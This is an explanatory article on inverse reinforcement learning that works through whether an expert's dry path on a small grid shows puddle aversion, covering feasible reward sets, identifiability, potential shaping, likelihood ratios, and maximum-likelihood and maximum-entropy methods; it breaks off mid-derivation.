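# Ambiguity in rewards inferred from demonstrations: did the expert avoid the puddles or just take a shortest path?

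## What does a machine infer when it watches an expert cross a grid?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, from observed behaviour and a model of the environment. Researchers call whoever produced the behaviour the expert, and assume that the expert acted to maximise the total of those numbers. Usually many reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well. This does little harm while the environment stays the same, but two reward functions that make the same action best in one environment can make different actions best in another.

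*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example of the problem, a grid of five by five cells with a start, a goal and some puddles. A dashed line marks the one path an expert took from start to goal, and the path enters no puddle. From this path alone, the learning algorithm has to estimate how much the expert values each of three cell properties: ground, puddle and goal.

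The expert may have steered around the puddles because it dislikes them, or it may care only about reaching the goal in few steps and have taken one of many equally short paths, which happens to be dry. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues mention both explanations. Their algorithm looks for the reward function that makes the observed path most probable, and it infers that the expert was avoiding the puddles. Later in the paper, they mix twelve walks on a second puddle grid, five from an imagined expert who always avoids the puddles and seven from one who ignores them, and have an algorithm sort the walks by expert. They call some of these walks ambiguous. *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Vroman, 2014), the lead author's doctoral thesis, repeats the original example almost word for word.

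### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, a model of someone who makes one decision after another. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, which on the grid is the cell where the walker stands. The actions are the moves up, down, left and right. The transitions give the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. In Vroman's example, steering left on an empty road in calm weather always puts a car in the left lane, so the transition is deterministic. On a slippery road, the same action sometimes leaves the car where it was.

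A Markov decision process also has a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ^*t*. With γ = 0.9, a puddle ten steps away counts about a third as much as one right in front of the walker.

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the states and actions an expert went through while doing a task. It shows much less than a policy, which specifies what to do in every state, including states the expert never reaches. On a five-by-five grid, a policy covers all 24 cells besides the goal, while a walk of eight steps shows the expert's choice in only eight.

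The reward function usually takes the form of a weighted sum of features, where a feature is a property of a state that the reward may depend on. For the puddle grid it looks like this:

$$R(s) = w_{\text{ground}}\,\phi_{\text{ground}}(s) + w_{\text{puddle}}\,\phi_{\text{puddle}}(s) + w_{\text{goal}}\,\phi_{\text{goal}}(s)$$

Each φ equals 1 in cells of its own kind and 0 elsewhere, so the learner only has to infer the three weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that with a reward of this form, the value of a policy depends only on how much of each feature the walker can expect to meet. For a single walk without discounting, that is the number of cells of each kind the walker enters. A walk that enters seven ground cells and then the goal earns 7*w*_ground + *w*_goal. Replacing one ground cell with a puddle changes the total to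 6*w*_ground + *w*_puddle + *w*_goal. The difference between the two walks is *w*_ground − *w*_puddle, which is positive if the expert dislikes puddles and zero if the expert doesn't care.

The list of features already excludes some explanations. An expert who likes to stay near the edge of the grid, or who dislikes turning corners, might take a dry path for reasons unrelated to water, but no setting of the three weights can represent those preferences. Abbeel and Ng point to the opposite extreme, a separate feature for every combination of state and action, which allows any reward function. That removes the restriction, but a reward function with a separate number for each cell can give two puddles different rewards, so even knowing the reward for a puddle on one grid would not help the learner predict the reward for a puddle on the next.

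### Planning and its inverse

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas planning works out the best behaviour from a reward function and a model of the environment. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe IRL as an inversion of reinforcement learning, the family of methods by which a machine learns good behaviour from the rewards it receives. Vroman credits the first definition of the problem to Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*.

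Inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour has no unique answer, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue in every version of the problem they study. In the simplest case, a reward function gives every state the same reward, which makes every behaviour equally good. That is not a plausible account of what the expert wanted, and methods exist to rule it out. It is harder to decide whether an expert who stayed dry was avoiding the puddles or just taking a shortest path, because both explanations are plausible.

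A machine could avoid the ambiguity by copying the expert's path. From the same start, it would reach the goal without stepping in a puddle, whether or not the expert meant to avoid them. But copying can fail when the machine starts somewhere else or the grid changes. In Abbeel and Ng's example of highway driving, replaying a driver's recorded path would not work because the traffic is different each time. Writing the reward function by hand is also hard. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but could not confidently state how driving well trades off speed, following distance, choice of lane and other factors.

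The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A method that copies the expert might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at intersections the expert never visited. A method that learns a reward from the same routes could learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which applies all over the city. Arora and Doshi add that even a slight change in the environment, such as in how reliably actions have their intended effect, can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function still holds. Abbeel and Ng write that reinforcement learning researchers generally presuppose that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

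Another experiment compared copying the expert with inferring the expert's rewards, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 square regions. A few regions carried rewards, and 30% of attempted moves failed and sent the walker in a random direction. The copying program took the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert before and moved at random everywhere else. The program that inferred a reward weight for each region came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while the copying program needed far more.

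Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm finds a policy that does about as well as the expert, but they say outright that it may never recover the expert's reward function. The algorithm matches the expert's feature totals, and a policy that matches them scores about the same as the expert under any weights, so the algorithm doesn't need the true ones. On the puddle grid, a machine that reaches the goal in as many steps as the expert and enters no puddle has matched the expert under both explanations. But the proof covers only the environment of the demonstration. If the puddles move, the machine needs to know the weight on puddles, which the expert's walk did not determine. A reward function does transfer better than a policy, provided it is the right one.

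### A simpler walk and three maps

All of this can be done by hand in a simplified version of the walk. The expert moves up, down, left or right, and every move succeeds. Each step gives a reward of −1, and entering a puddle cell subtracts a further *c*. There is no discounting, and the walk ends at the goal. Gammelli and colleagues use nearly the same world as a teaching exercise, with four deterministic moves and a reward of −1 everywhere except in the absorbing states, where the walk is over and the reward is 0.

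The puddle cost *c* is the extra cost of entering one puddle cell, measured in steps. An expert with *c* = 3 would take two extra steps to avoid entering a puddle cell, but not four. (On a grid like this, the lengths of two routes between the same endpoints always differ by an even number of steps.) An averse expert has a puddle cost above zero, an indifferent expert has a puddle cost of zero, and an expert who likes puddles has a negative one. A dry route is a path from start to goal that enters no puddle, and a wet route enters at least one.

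The reward for a walk is then minus the number of steps, minus *c* times the number of puddle cells entered. In the earlier notation, *w*_ground is −1 and *w*_puddle is −1 − *c*. The weight on the goal doesn't affect the choice of route, because every finished walk enters the goal exactly once. Without a discount, entering a puddle reduces the total reward by the same amount early or late in the walk, and the total stays finite because the walk ends.

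These simplifications remove most of the degeneracy. A reward function that is the same everywhere no longer qualifies, since finishing sooner now saves steps. Multiplying all the weights by ten no longer gives a new reward function, since the step fixes the unit. Only one number is still unknown, and any remaining ambiguity is about puddles.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues show their puddles in a figure but don't list the positions in the text, so the three maps below are invented for the arithmetic. S marks the start, G the goal and P a puddle.

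```
  Map A          Map B          Map C

. . . . G
. . . . .      . . P . .      . . . . .
. . P . .      S . . . G      S . P . G
. . . . .      . . . . .      . . . . .
S . . . .
```

Map A is a five-by-five grid with one puddle in the centre, and the expert crosses the grid from corner to corner. On map B, the start and goal are at opposite ends of a row, with the puddle just above it. Map C is the same as map B except that the puddle is one cell lower, on the direct path, and the dry path around it is longer.

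| Map | Cost of the cheapest dry route | Cost of the shortest wet route |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 + *c* |
| B | 4 | 6 + *c* |
| C | 6 | 4 + *c* |

One expert is averse to puddles, with *c* = 3, and another is indifferent to them. On map A, a shortest route consists of four moves right and four moves up in some order, which makes 70 routes. There are six ways to reach the centre cell and six ways to go on from it, so 36 routes are wet and 34 are dry. The averse expert takes a dry route, and the indifferent expert, who has no preference among the 70, may take the same one. On map B, both experts walk straight along the row in four steps, because getting wet would mean leaving the row and coming back.

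On map C they part. The way to see it is to plan as a machine would, backwards from the goal. Write *J*(*s*) for the lowest cost of getting from cell *s* to the goal. It satisfies

$$J(s) = \min_{s'}\left[\,1 + c\,\phi_{\text{puddle}}(s') + J(s')\,\right], \qquad J(\text{goal}) = 0,$$

where *s'* ranges over the neighbouring cells. The cell just left of the goal has *J* = 1. The puddle cell, one further to the left, has *J* = 2, since the expert standing in it has already paid for getting wet. The cell before the puddle is where the decision falls. Going straight on costs 1 + *c* for the step into the puddle and 2 from there, so 3 + *c* in all. Going around takes five steps. The start lies one step further back, which gives the 4 + *c* and 6 in the table.

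On map C, the indifferent expert incurs a penalty of 4 on the direct route and 6 on the detour, so this expert wades. For the averse expert with *c* = 3, the direct route's penalty is 7 and the detour's is still 6, so this expert goes around. A machine could not have told the two apart from identical demonstrations on maps A and B. However, some averse experts may still act like the indifferent one on map C. The two routes tie at *c* = 2, and an expert with *c* = 1 dislikes puddles but still wades, because the direct route's penalty is 5 and the detour's is 6.

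## Which attitudes to puddles does one dry path allow?

If the expert is perfectly optimal, no route from start to goal costs less than the one the expert took. Every route the expert passed up therefore gives an inequality. Say the expert took a dry route of *D* steps and could have taken a wet route of *W* steps through *k* puddle cells. The dry route costs *D* and the wet one costs *W* + *kc*, so

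$$D \le W + kc, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad c \ge \frac{D-W}{k}.$$

The numerator is the number of steps the expert would have saved by taking the wet route. If the expert took the wet route instead, the inequality reverses and *c* is at most (*D* − *W*)/*k*.

| Dry route taken | Wet route passed up | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 8 steps, two puddles | *c* ≥ 1 |
| Map A, 8 steps | 8 steps, one puddle | *c* ≥ 0 |
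| Map B, 4 steps | 6 steps, one puddle | *c* ≥ −2 |
| Map C, 6 steps | 4 steps, one puddle | *c* ≥ 2 |

The 10-step route and the detour on map C prove that the expert dislikes puddles, because both times the expert walked two extra steps to stay dry. On map A, the expert may be indifferent to puddles, and on map B may even like them a little. With *c* = −1, a puddle is worth one extra step, but reaching the nearest one takes two.

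The bound from map B is less informative than it looks, because *c* ≥ −2 already follows from the expert reaching the goal on any map with a puddle within reach. An expert with *c* below −2 would gain by stepping in and out of a puddle forever, since each round trip takes two steps, and would never go to the goal.

A dry path can show that the expert dislikes puddles only if the expert gave up some advantage to take it. An expert who takes a dry path that is also a shortest path gives up nothing. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' dry path may be one of many shortest paths, in which case it shows at most that *c* ≥ 0.

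A dry path also never gives an upper limit on *c*, because its cost is *D* whatever the value of *c*. An expert with *c* = 3 and one with *c* = 1,000 would both take the detour on map C. A wet path can give both an upper and a lower limit. Suppose the expert takes an 8-step route through one puddle when a 10-step dry route and a 6-step route through three puddles are also available. Passing up the dry route shows that *c* is at most 2, and passing up the wetter one shows that *c* is at least 1.

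Sometimes no value of *c* makes the expert's path optimal. If the expert takes a dry route of 10 steps when a dry route of 8 exists, the expert either made a mistake or cares about something besides ground, puddles and the goal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, allow for mistakes by letting each demonstrator fall short of the optimum by up to a stated amount. If that amount is ε steps, the lower bound on *c* drops to (*D* − *W* − ε)/*k*. If the expert might waste two steps, the detour on map C shows only that *c* ≥ 0.

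### The general condition

The same comparison works in any environment. Kim and colleagues describe a behaviour by how often it takes each action in each state, with later occurrences discounted. A reward function explains the expert's behaviour if no other possible behaviour earns a higher total under it. Each alternative gives one inequality on the reward function, as each wet route did above.

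Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition that checks single decisions instead of whole routes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it as follows. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

The symbols mean:

- *R* is a column of numbers, the reward for each state.
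- *P*_*a* is a table with one row per state. The row for state *s* gives the probability of each next state if the expert takes action *a* in *s*. On the puddle grid, where every move succeeds, each row has a single 1 and otherwise zeros.
- *P*_π is the same kind of table for the policy. Its row for *s* comes from the table of whichever action the policy picks in *s*.
- γ is the discount factor, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any column of numbers unchanged.

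The inverse matrix times *R* equals the sum *R* + γ*P*_π*R* + γ²*P*_π²*R* + …, a column *V* that lists the discounted total reward the expert collects from each state by following the policy. The condition requires *P*_π*V* to be at least as large as *P*_*a**V* in every row. So in every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high under the policy's action as under any other. The reward for the current state doesn't affect the comparison, because the expert gets it whichever action it takes.

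This condition also covers longer detours, even though it tests only one changed action at a time. At the last departure from the policy in any detour, the expert does at least as well by following the policy instead. Once that departure is removed, the same holds for the one before it, and so on back to the start.

For an expert who goes around the puddle on map C, the important row belongs to the cell just before the puddle. From there, the detour takes five steps and the direct way takes three. The condition is

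$$(1 + c) + \gamma + \gamma^2 \;\ge\; 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \gamma^4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c \ge \gamma^3 + \gamma^4.$$

Without discounting, this gives *c* ≥ 2, as before. With γ = 0.9, the bound falls to about 1.39, because the puddle is directly ahead, while the two steps the expert could save come at the end of the detour and count for less.

Once the policy is known, *R* is the only unknown in the condition, and every row is a linear inequality in *R*. A five-by-five grid has 24 cells besides the goal, with three alternative actions in each, so there are 72 inequalities. Each one restricts *R* to one side of a flat boundary in the space of reward functions. Amin and Singh also set a lowest and a highest possible reward, so the reward functions that satisfy every constraint form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. Any weighted average of two reward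 functions in the polytope is also in it. In the simplified walk, where only *c* is unknown, the polytope is an interval. If *c* = 0 and *c* = 3 both explain the expert's policy, so does every value between them.

This polytope is the consistent set, the set of all reward functions under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Many researchers call it the feasible set, as in *Reward Compatibility* (2025). If each action in each state can have its own reward, the set is never empty. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, point out that a reward of 0 for whatever the expert did and −1 for everything else explains any behaviour.

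### Why a walk leaves more open than a policy

The condition above requires a full policy, but a single walk shows only part of one. Amin and Singh therefore count a reward function as consistent with a walk if some choice of the missing actions makes the whole policy optimal.

Lazzati and colleagues draw a similar distinction between two definitions of the feasible set. The older one requires the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. Theirs requires only that the policy earn the highest possible total reward from the start, so the expert's choices in states it never reaches don't matter. Every reward function that meets the older definition also meets theirs, but not the other way around. They argue that the older set is an unrealistic target for a machine that has only recordings, unless the recordings cover every state.

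How much a full policy adds depends on the map. Suppose the expert starts in the bottom left corner of map C, walks along the bottom row and then steps up to the goal. This walk takes five steps, the same as the shortest route through the puddle, so it shows only that *c* ≥ 0. A full policy would also include the expert's choice in the cell just left of the puddle. If the expert would go around from there, *c* is at least 2.

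On map B, a full policy can raise the bound from −2 to 0. The cell to the left of the puddle has two equally short routes to the goal, one of them through the puddle, and an expert who likes puddles even slightly would take that one. On map A, the full policy adds no information beyond the dry walk, because every cell has at least one shortest route to the goal that avoids the puddle, so the expert never has to take a longer route to stay dry.

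Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* which rewards remain possible even with unlimited recordings of an optimal expert. In states that the expert could reach but never visits, the reward can vary greatly, but it cannot be so high that going there would have been better. On map B, the reward for entering the puddle has no lower limit, but it cannot exceed +1, which corresponds to *c* = −2.

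### Two kinds of ambiguity

Some of the remaining reward functions express the same preferences on different scales. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational unidentifiability. They define two reward functions as behaviourally equivalent if both have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. They prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every state's reward, always gives an equivalent reward function. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) are equivalent to (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), because subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3 turns the first set into the second.

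The constant has to be added to the reward of every state, including the goal, where the expert stays forever after arriving. Adding 2 only to the steps before the goal would change the reward per step from −1 to +1, and the expert would do best never to reach the goal.

Amin and Singh put the all-zero reward function under the same heading. With *R* = 0, every inequality in Ng and Russell's condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, so every policy is optimal. No further observation can rule this out, since someone who wants nothing may behave in any way, including exactly like someone with a purpose. Amin and Singh therefore let a learning algorithm give any answer when the true rewards are all equal. In all other cases it has to find the true reward function, up to scale and an added constant. (The indifferent expert is a different case, since that expert does want to reach the goal.)

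Amin and Singh use the term experimental unidentifiability for reward functions that explain the same observations but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Their example is a walled grid where an agent takes a shortest path to a cell *x* from wherever it starts. Perhaps only *x* is rewarding, or perhaps another cell, *y*, is rewarding too, though less so, and the agent goes through *y* whenever that doesn't lengthen the trip. The agent's policy is the same in both cases, so an observer has to watch it in other mazes to tell them apart. The puddle example has the same structure, with a cell the expert may dislike in place of one the agent may like.

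Their theory also gives a direct test of which kind of ambiguity the puddle question involves. They rescale every reward function that isn't constant so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and prove that two reward functions are behaviourally equivalent exactly when their rescaled versions match. On the puddle grid, with 0 for resting at the goal:

| | Ground | Puddle | Goal | Rescaled |
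|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent expert, *c* = 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Averse expert, *c* = 3 | −1 | −4 | 0 | 0.75, 0, 1 |

The rescaled rewards differ, so the two experts must behave differently in some environment, such as Map C. The ambiguity about puddles is therefore experimental, and no choice of units will remove it.

Much of the earlier work dealt with the ambiguity by choosing one reward function from those consistent with the demonstrations. Ng and Russell suggest choosing one that separates the observed policy from the alternatives as much as possible. Amin and Singh describe this rule as adding up the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one across all states, then subtracting a penalty for large rewards.

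On map A, suppose the policy is dry everywhere and moves up from the cell left of the puddle. The next best action is to go right, into the puddle, and the gap between the two actions is *c*. The gap grows with *c* until *c* reaches 2, when turning back becomes the next best action. So unless the penalty outweighs this, the rule favours an averse expert. This preference comes from the rule, though, because an indifferent expert satisfies all the same inequalities. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues similarly describe their own algorithm as looking for rewards that also explain why the other possible behaviours are worse.

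### Potential shaping

When rewards can depend on the move from one state to the next, there is another way to change the numbers without changing the behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell describe it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, from 1999. Give each state *s* any number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for every move from *s* to *s'*. This is potential shaping, and it never changes which policies are optimal. In the simplified walk, without discounting, the additions along a route cancel except at the two ends and leave Φ(goal) − Φ(start). Every route between the same two points gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

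Potential shaping can produce a reward function that seems to penalise puddles but doesn't. For example, if each puddle cell has a potential of −5 and every other cell has a potential of 0, moving from ground into a puddle has a reward of −6 instead of −1, and moving back out has a reward of +4. An expert with these rewards loses an extra 5 on entering a puddle and regains it on leaving, so it is indifferent to puddles, even though the reward for stepping in, taken alone, suggests that it would avoid them.

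Raising the puddle penalty *c* by 1 lowers the return of a wet route by *k* and leaves the return of a dry route unchanged, whereas a potential changes both returns by the same amount. No potential can therefore turn an averse expert's rewards into an indifferent expert's. Ng, Harada and Russell also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, shaping and positive rescaling are the only reward changes guaranteed not to lead to worse policies.

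Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, covers a noisily optimal expert, who usually favours better actions but sometimes takes worse ones, choosing each with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Shaping doesn't change this expert's behaviour either, because it raises or lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. Kang also restates Magnac and Thesmar's (2002) result that, when the environment and discount factor are known, two reward functions that give such an expert the same choice probabilities in every state differ only by a potential.

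Since no potential can reproduce a puddle cost, a machine could calculate *c* exactly if it had this noisy expert's choice probabilities in every cell of map A. From a perfect expert's dry policy on the same map, it could conclude only that *c* ≥ 0. The noisy expert's choices provide more information because it sometimes steps into the puddle, and how often it does so depends on how much it minds.

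## How much evidence is it that the expert stayed dry?

A dry walk across map A is some evidence that the expert dislikes puddles, because an averse expert always stays dry on this map and an indifferent expert does so only part of the time. It doesn't prove the dislike, because the walk is consistent with every puddle penalty from zero upwards. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability that an averse expert would take the observed walk, divided by the probability that an indifferent expert would.

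Suppose each expert picks uniformly at random among the routes that are best for them. The indifferent expert then takes each of the 70 shortest routes with probability 1/70, while the averse expert takes each of the 34 dry ones with probability 1/34. The likelihood ratio for any dry route is therefore 70/34, or about 2.06. The ratio is the same for *c* = 0.1 and *c* = 1,000, because any positive *c* rules out the same 36 wet routes.

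By Bayes' rule, the odds of aversion after the walk are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the two explanations start out equally likely, one dry walk raises the probability of aversion from 50% to 67%.

The ratio depends heavily on the map. If puddles fill the whole central block of three by three cells, only two shortest routes stay dry, one along each pair of edges, and the ratio rises to 35. On map B, the straight row is the only shortest route. Both experts are certain to take it, so the ratio is 1 and seeing the walk doesn't change the odds between them.

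| Map | Shortest routes | Dry ones | Likelihood ratio | Aversion, from 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| A | 70 | 34 | 2.06 | 19% | 67% | 95% |
| A, with the central block flooded | 70 | 2 | 35 | 80% | 97% | 99.7% |

When nearly every other good route was wet, a dry walk is strong evidence that the expert was avoiding the puddles. Methods that look for forbidden cells rank the candidates similarly, by how many good paths each would rule out. On the original map A, someone who began with a firm opinion either way would keep it.

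### Choosing routes or choosing steps

An expert may choose one step at a time rather than compare whole routes, picking at random whenever two moves are equally good. On map A, the averse and indifferent experts would then behave differently only in the cell just left of the puddle and the cell just below it. In those cells, the indifferent expert is equally likely to enter the puddle or avoid it, while the averse expert always avoids it. The averse expert is therefore twice as likely as the indifferent one to take a given dry route through either cell. No shortest route passes through both cells, so this factor of two applies at most once.

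Ten of the 34 dry routes, those that begin with three steps in the same direction, miss both cells and so have a ratio of 1. Although these routes keep well away from the puddle at first, they are no evidence of aversion under this model, because the expert never stood in a cell from which the puddle was an equally good next move. With the central block flooded, every dry route passes through three such cells. The ratio is then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which raises the probability of aversion from 50% to 89%. Under the first model, the ratio was 35.

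If experts choose one step at a time, the ratio also depends on the direction of travel. The route that goes one step right, four steps up and three steps right passes the cell left of the puddle, where a shortest path could continue into the puddle, so its ratio is 2. For an expert who walks the same route in reverse, no shortest path leads from any cell on the route directly into the puddle, so the ratio is 1. If experts choose whole routes, the ratio is 70/34 in both directions.

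Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) illustrate the disagreement in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with three equally good routes between two points, where two of the routes start along the same stretch. An expert who chooses among whole routes takes each a third of the time. An expert who chooses at each fork takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time, and these proportions change for the return trip. Ziebart and colleagues consider this a defect of step-by-step models, known as label bias.

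The two models give different probabilities because choosing among whole routes favors steps that leave more shortest routes to the goal. On map A, ten shortest routes lead from the cell left of the puddle to the goal, six through the puddle and four over the top. An indifferent expert who reaches that cell enters the puddle with probability 6/10 if they chose a whole route at random, and 1/2 if they toss a coin there.

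Evidence about which model fits people better is mixed. Ziebart and colleagues compared the two on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The most likely route under the whole-route model shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77.3% for the step-by-step model. The whole-route model also gave the actual route nearly three times as much probability on a typical trip.

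Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, found the opposite weakness in a small online experiment. They showed people a grid with an obstacle in the middle and equally short routes around it. With one good route on each side, 47.5% chose the left. When other participants saw two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there, 41% chose the left. The whole-route model predicts 23%, because three of the four good routes were now on the right. People seem to treat near-identical routes more or less as one option, though only 37 people saw the extra routes.

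This matters for the puddle grid because the ratios of 2.06 and 35 come entirely from counting routes. In their simplest alternative, Bobu and colleagues treat all routes with identical features as one option and divide its probability equally among them. If the features are steps and puddle cells, an indifferent expert choosing among the shortest routes on map A has two options, dry or wet, so the ratio is 2. With the central block flooded, a shortest route can enter between zero and five puddle cells, which makes six options and a ratio of 6, compared with 35 under the whole-route model. All of these models give roughly the same ratio for one puddle, but for the flooded block the ratio is 6, 8 or 35, depending on how an indifferent expert chooses among routes.

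### Finding the most probable rewards

The experts discussed so far have made no mistakes. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues ran maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (MLIRL) on their puddle grid. This algorithm assumes a noisily optimal expert and looks for the reward weights that make the recorded walk most probable. It starts with random weights for ground, puddle and goal, then repeats four steps.

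1. It works out the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of each action in each state under the current weights:

$$Q(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{a'}\pi(s',a')\,Q(s',a').$$

Here *T*(*s*, *a*, *s'*) is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s'*. MLIRL uses an average of the values of all the next actions, weighted by how likely the expert is to take them, where ordinary planning would use only the value of the best one. The average has no kinks where one action overtakes another, so its slope always exists.

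2. It turns the values into choice probabilities, called a Boltzmann policy:

$$\pi(s,a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}.$$

The number β sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 the expert is equally likely to pick any action, and as β grows, the probability that it picks a best action approaches 1.

3. It multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded moves and takes the logarithm. The result is the log-likelihood of the walk.

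4. It calculates how the log-likelihood would change with a small change in each weight, and shifts the weights in the direction that raises it. This is gradient ascent.

The values in step 1 and the policy in step 2 depend on each other, so the algorithm alternates between computing the two. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues repeated this 100 times in their experiments.

The goal receives the highest weight on the puddle grid, because otherwise the expert would have preferred to go somewhere else. Giving puddles a lower weight than ground makes the expert's walk even more probable. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues conclude that the likelihood is greatest assuming the expert "intentionally missed the puddles". The walk has a probability of 0.1662 under the fitted weights.

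The probabilities of the moves in any cell add up to one, so lowering the weight on puddles takes probability away from the move into the puddle and shares it among the other moves, including the one the expert made. The demonstrated move becomes more probable in this way for anyone who walked past a puddle, whatever their reasons.

The comparison also favors separate weights for ground and puddle. An indifferent expert is the special case in which the two weights are equal. A search that can set them separately can also set them equal, so its best fit is never worse than the best fit for an indifferent expert, and is nearly always at least slightly better. Measuring the evidence would require comparing 0.1662 with the highest probability that equal weights can achieve, which the paper doesn't give. If that probability were 0.08, the ratio would be about 2, much as on map A.

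The value of β can't explain the result. The 2011 paper uses β = 0.5, and Vroman's thesis uses 0.75 and reports the same 0.1662. This is expected, because raising β and shrinking all the weights in proportion leaves every choice probability unchanged.

MLIRL had only one walk to learn from on the puddle grid, but it does well with more. In a separate test on a 16-by-16 grid, where 30% of moves did not go as intended, it earned more reward than six other methods once it had 30 or more walks.

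### A puddle cost without a ceiling

Ziebart and colleagues also maximise a likelihood, but their model gives probabilities to whole paths. They look for a distribution over paths whose average feature counts match the expert's. Many distributions do, so they choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the matching allows. In a world where every move succeeds, the probability of a path ζ comes out as

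$$P(\zeta\mid w) = \frac{e^{w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{w\cdot f_{\zeta'}},$$

where *f*_ζ lists how many cells of each kind the path enters. Equally rewarding paths have equal probabilities, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by *e*, about 2.72.

The effect of the puddle weight is easy to derive. Write *n*_ζ for the number of puddle cells on path ζ. The log-likelihood of the observed path is *w* · *f*_obs − log *Z*(*w*). When *w*_puddle changes, the first term changes at the rate *n*_obs. For the second,

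$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial w_{\text{puddle}}} = \frac{1}{Z(w)}\sum_\zeta n_\zeta\, e^{w\cdot f_\zeta} = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid w)\,n_\zeta,$$

which is the number of puddle cells the model expects the expert to enter. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial \log P(\text{observed path})}{\partial w_{\text{puddle}}} = n_{\text{obs}} - E[n],$$

or observed puddle visits minus expected ones. If the expert entered no puddle, *n*_obs is zero. The expected number is above zero at any finite weight, as long as some possible path is wet. So the gradient is always negative, and lowering the puddle weight always improves the fit.

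On Map A, a dry route is only weak evidence that the expert was avoiding the puddles. Ziebart and colleagues restrict their taxi model to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, and we can do the same here with the 70 shortest. These all have the same length, so each dry route has probability 1/(34 + 36*e*^(−*c*)).

| Puddle cost *c* | Probability of the observed dry route | Expected puddle visits |
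|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.12% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 2.79% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 2.94% | 0.00005 |
| Without limit | 2.94% | 0 |

Raising *c* from 3 to infinity makes the walk only 5% more probable. But the probability keeps rising as *c* grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. A program that uses gradient ascent will return whatever value of *c* it has when it reaches its step limit.

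On map B, a noisily optimal expert might sometimes take a six-step route, and 9 of the 31 possible six-step routes go through the puddle. If we count all routes of up to six steps, even an infinitely averse expert is only 1.3 times as likely as an indifferent one to walk straight along the row. The estimated penalty for the puddle is again infinite, so a huge estimate doesn't mean that the evidence was strong.

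*Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) describes the method as finding the "most non-committal" reward function that is consistent with the demonstrations. This is a fair description for features the expert sometimes met and sometimes avoided. But if a feature never appears in the demonstrations, no finite weight works, because the expected number of visits must be exactly zero. The model can therefore spread probability across the dry paths, but it must give none to paths through puddles.

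A penalty on large weights fixes this, and Ziebart and colleagues' training procedure has a similar effect. They explain that such a penalty allows for uncertainty about the feature counts, which come from a limited number of demonstrations. On map A, subtracting 0.1 from the log-likelihood for every unit of puddle cost gives an estimate of *c* ≈ 2.3. A penalty of 0.01 gives 4.7, and any penalty above 0.51 gives zero. The walk is the same each time, so whether the expert appears strongly averse, mildly averse or indifferent to puddles depends on the penalty.

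The gradient isn't peculiar to models of whole paths. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same difference between observed and expected features for an expert who chooses step by step. Their expert values a state at

$$V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},$$

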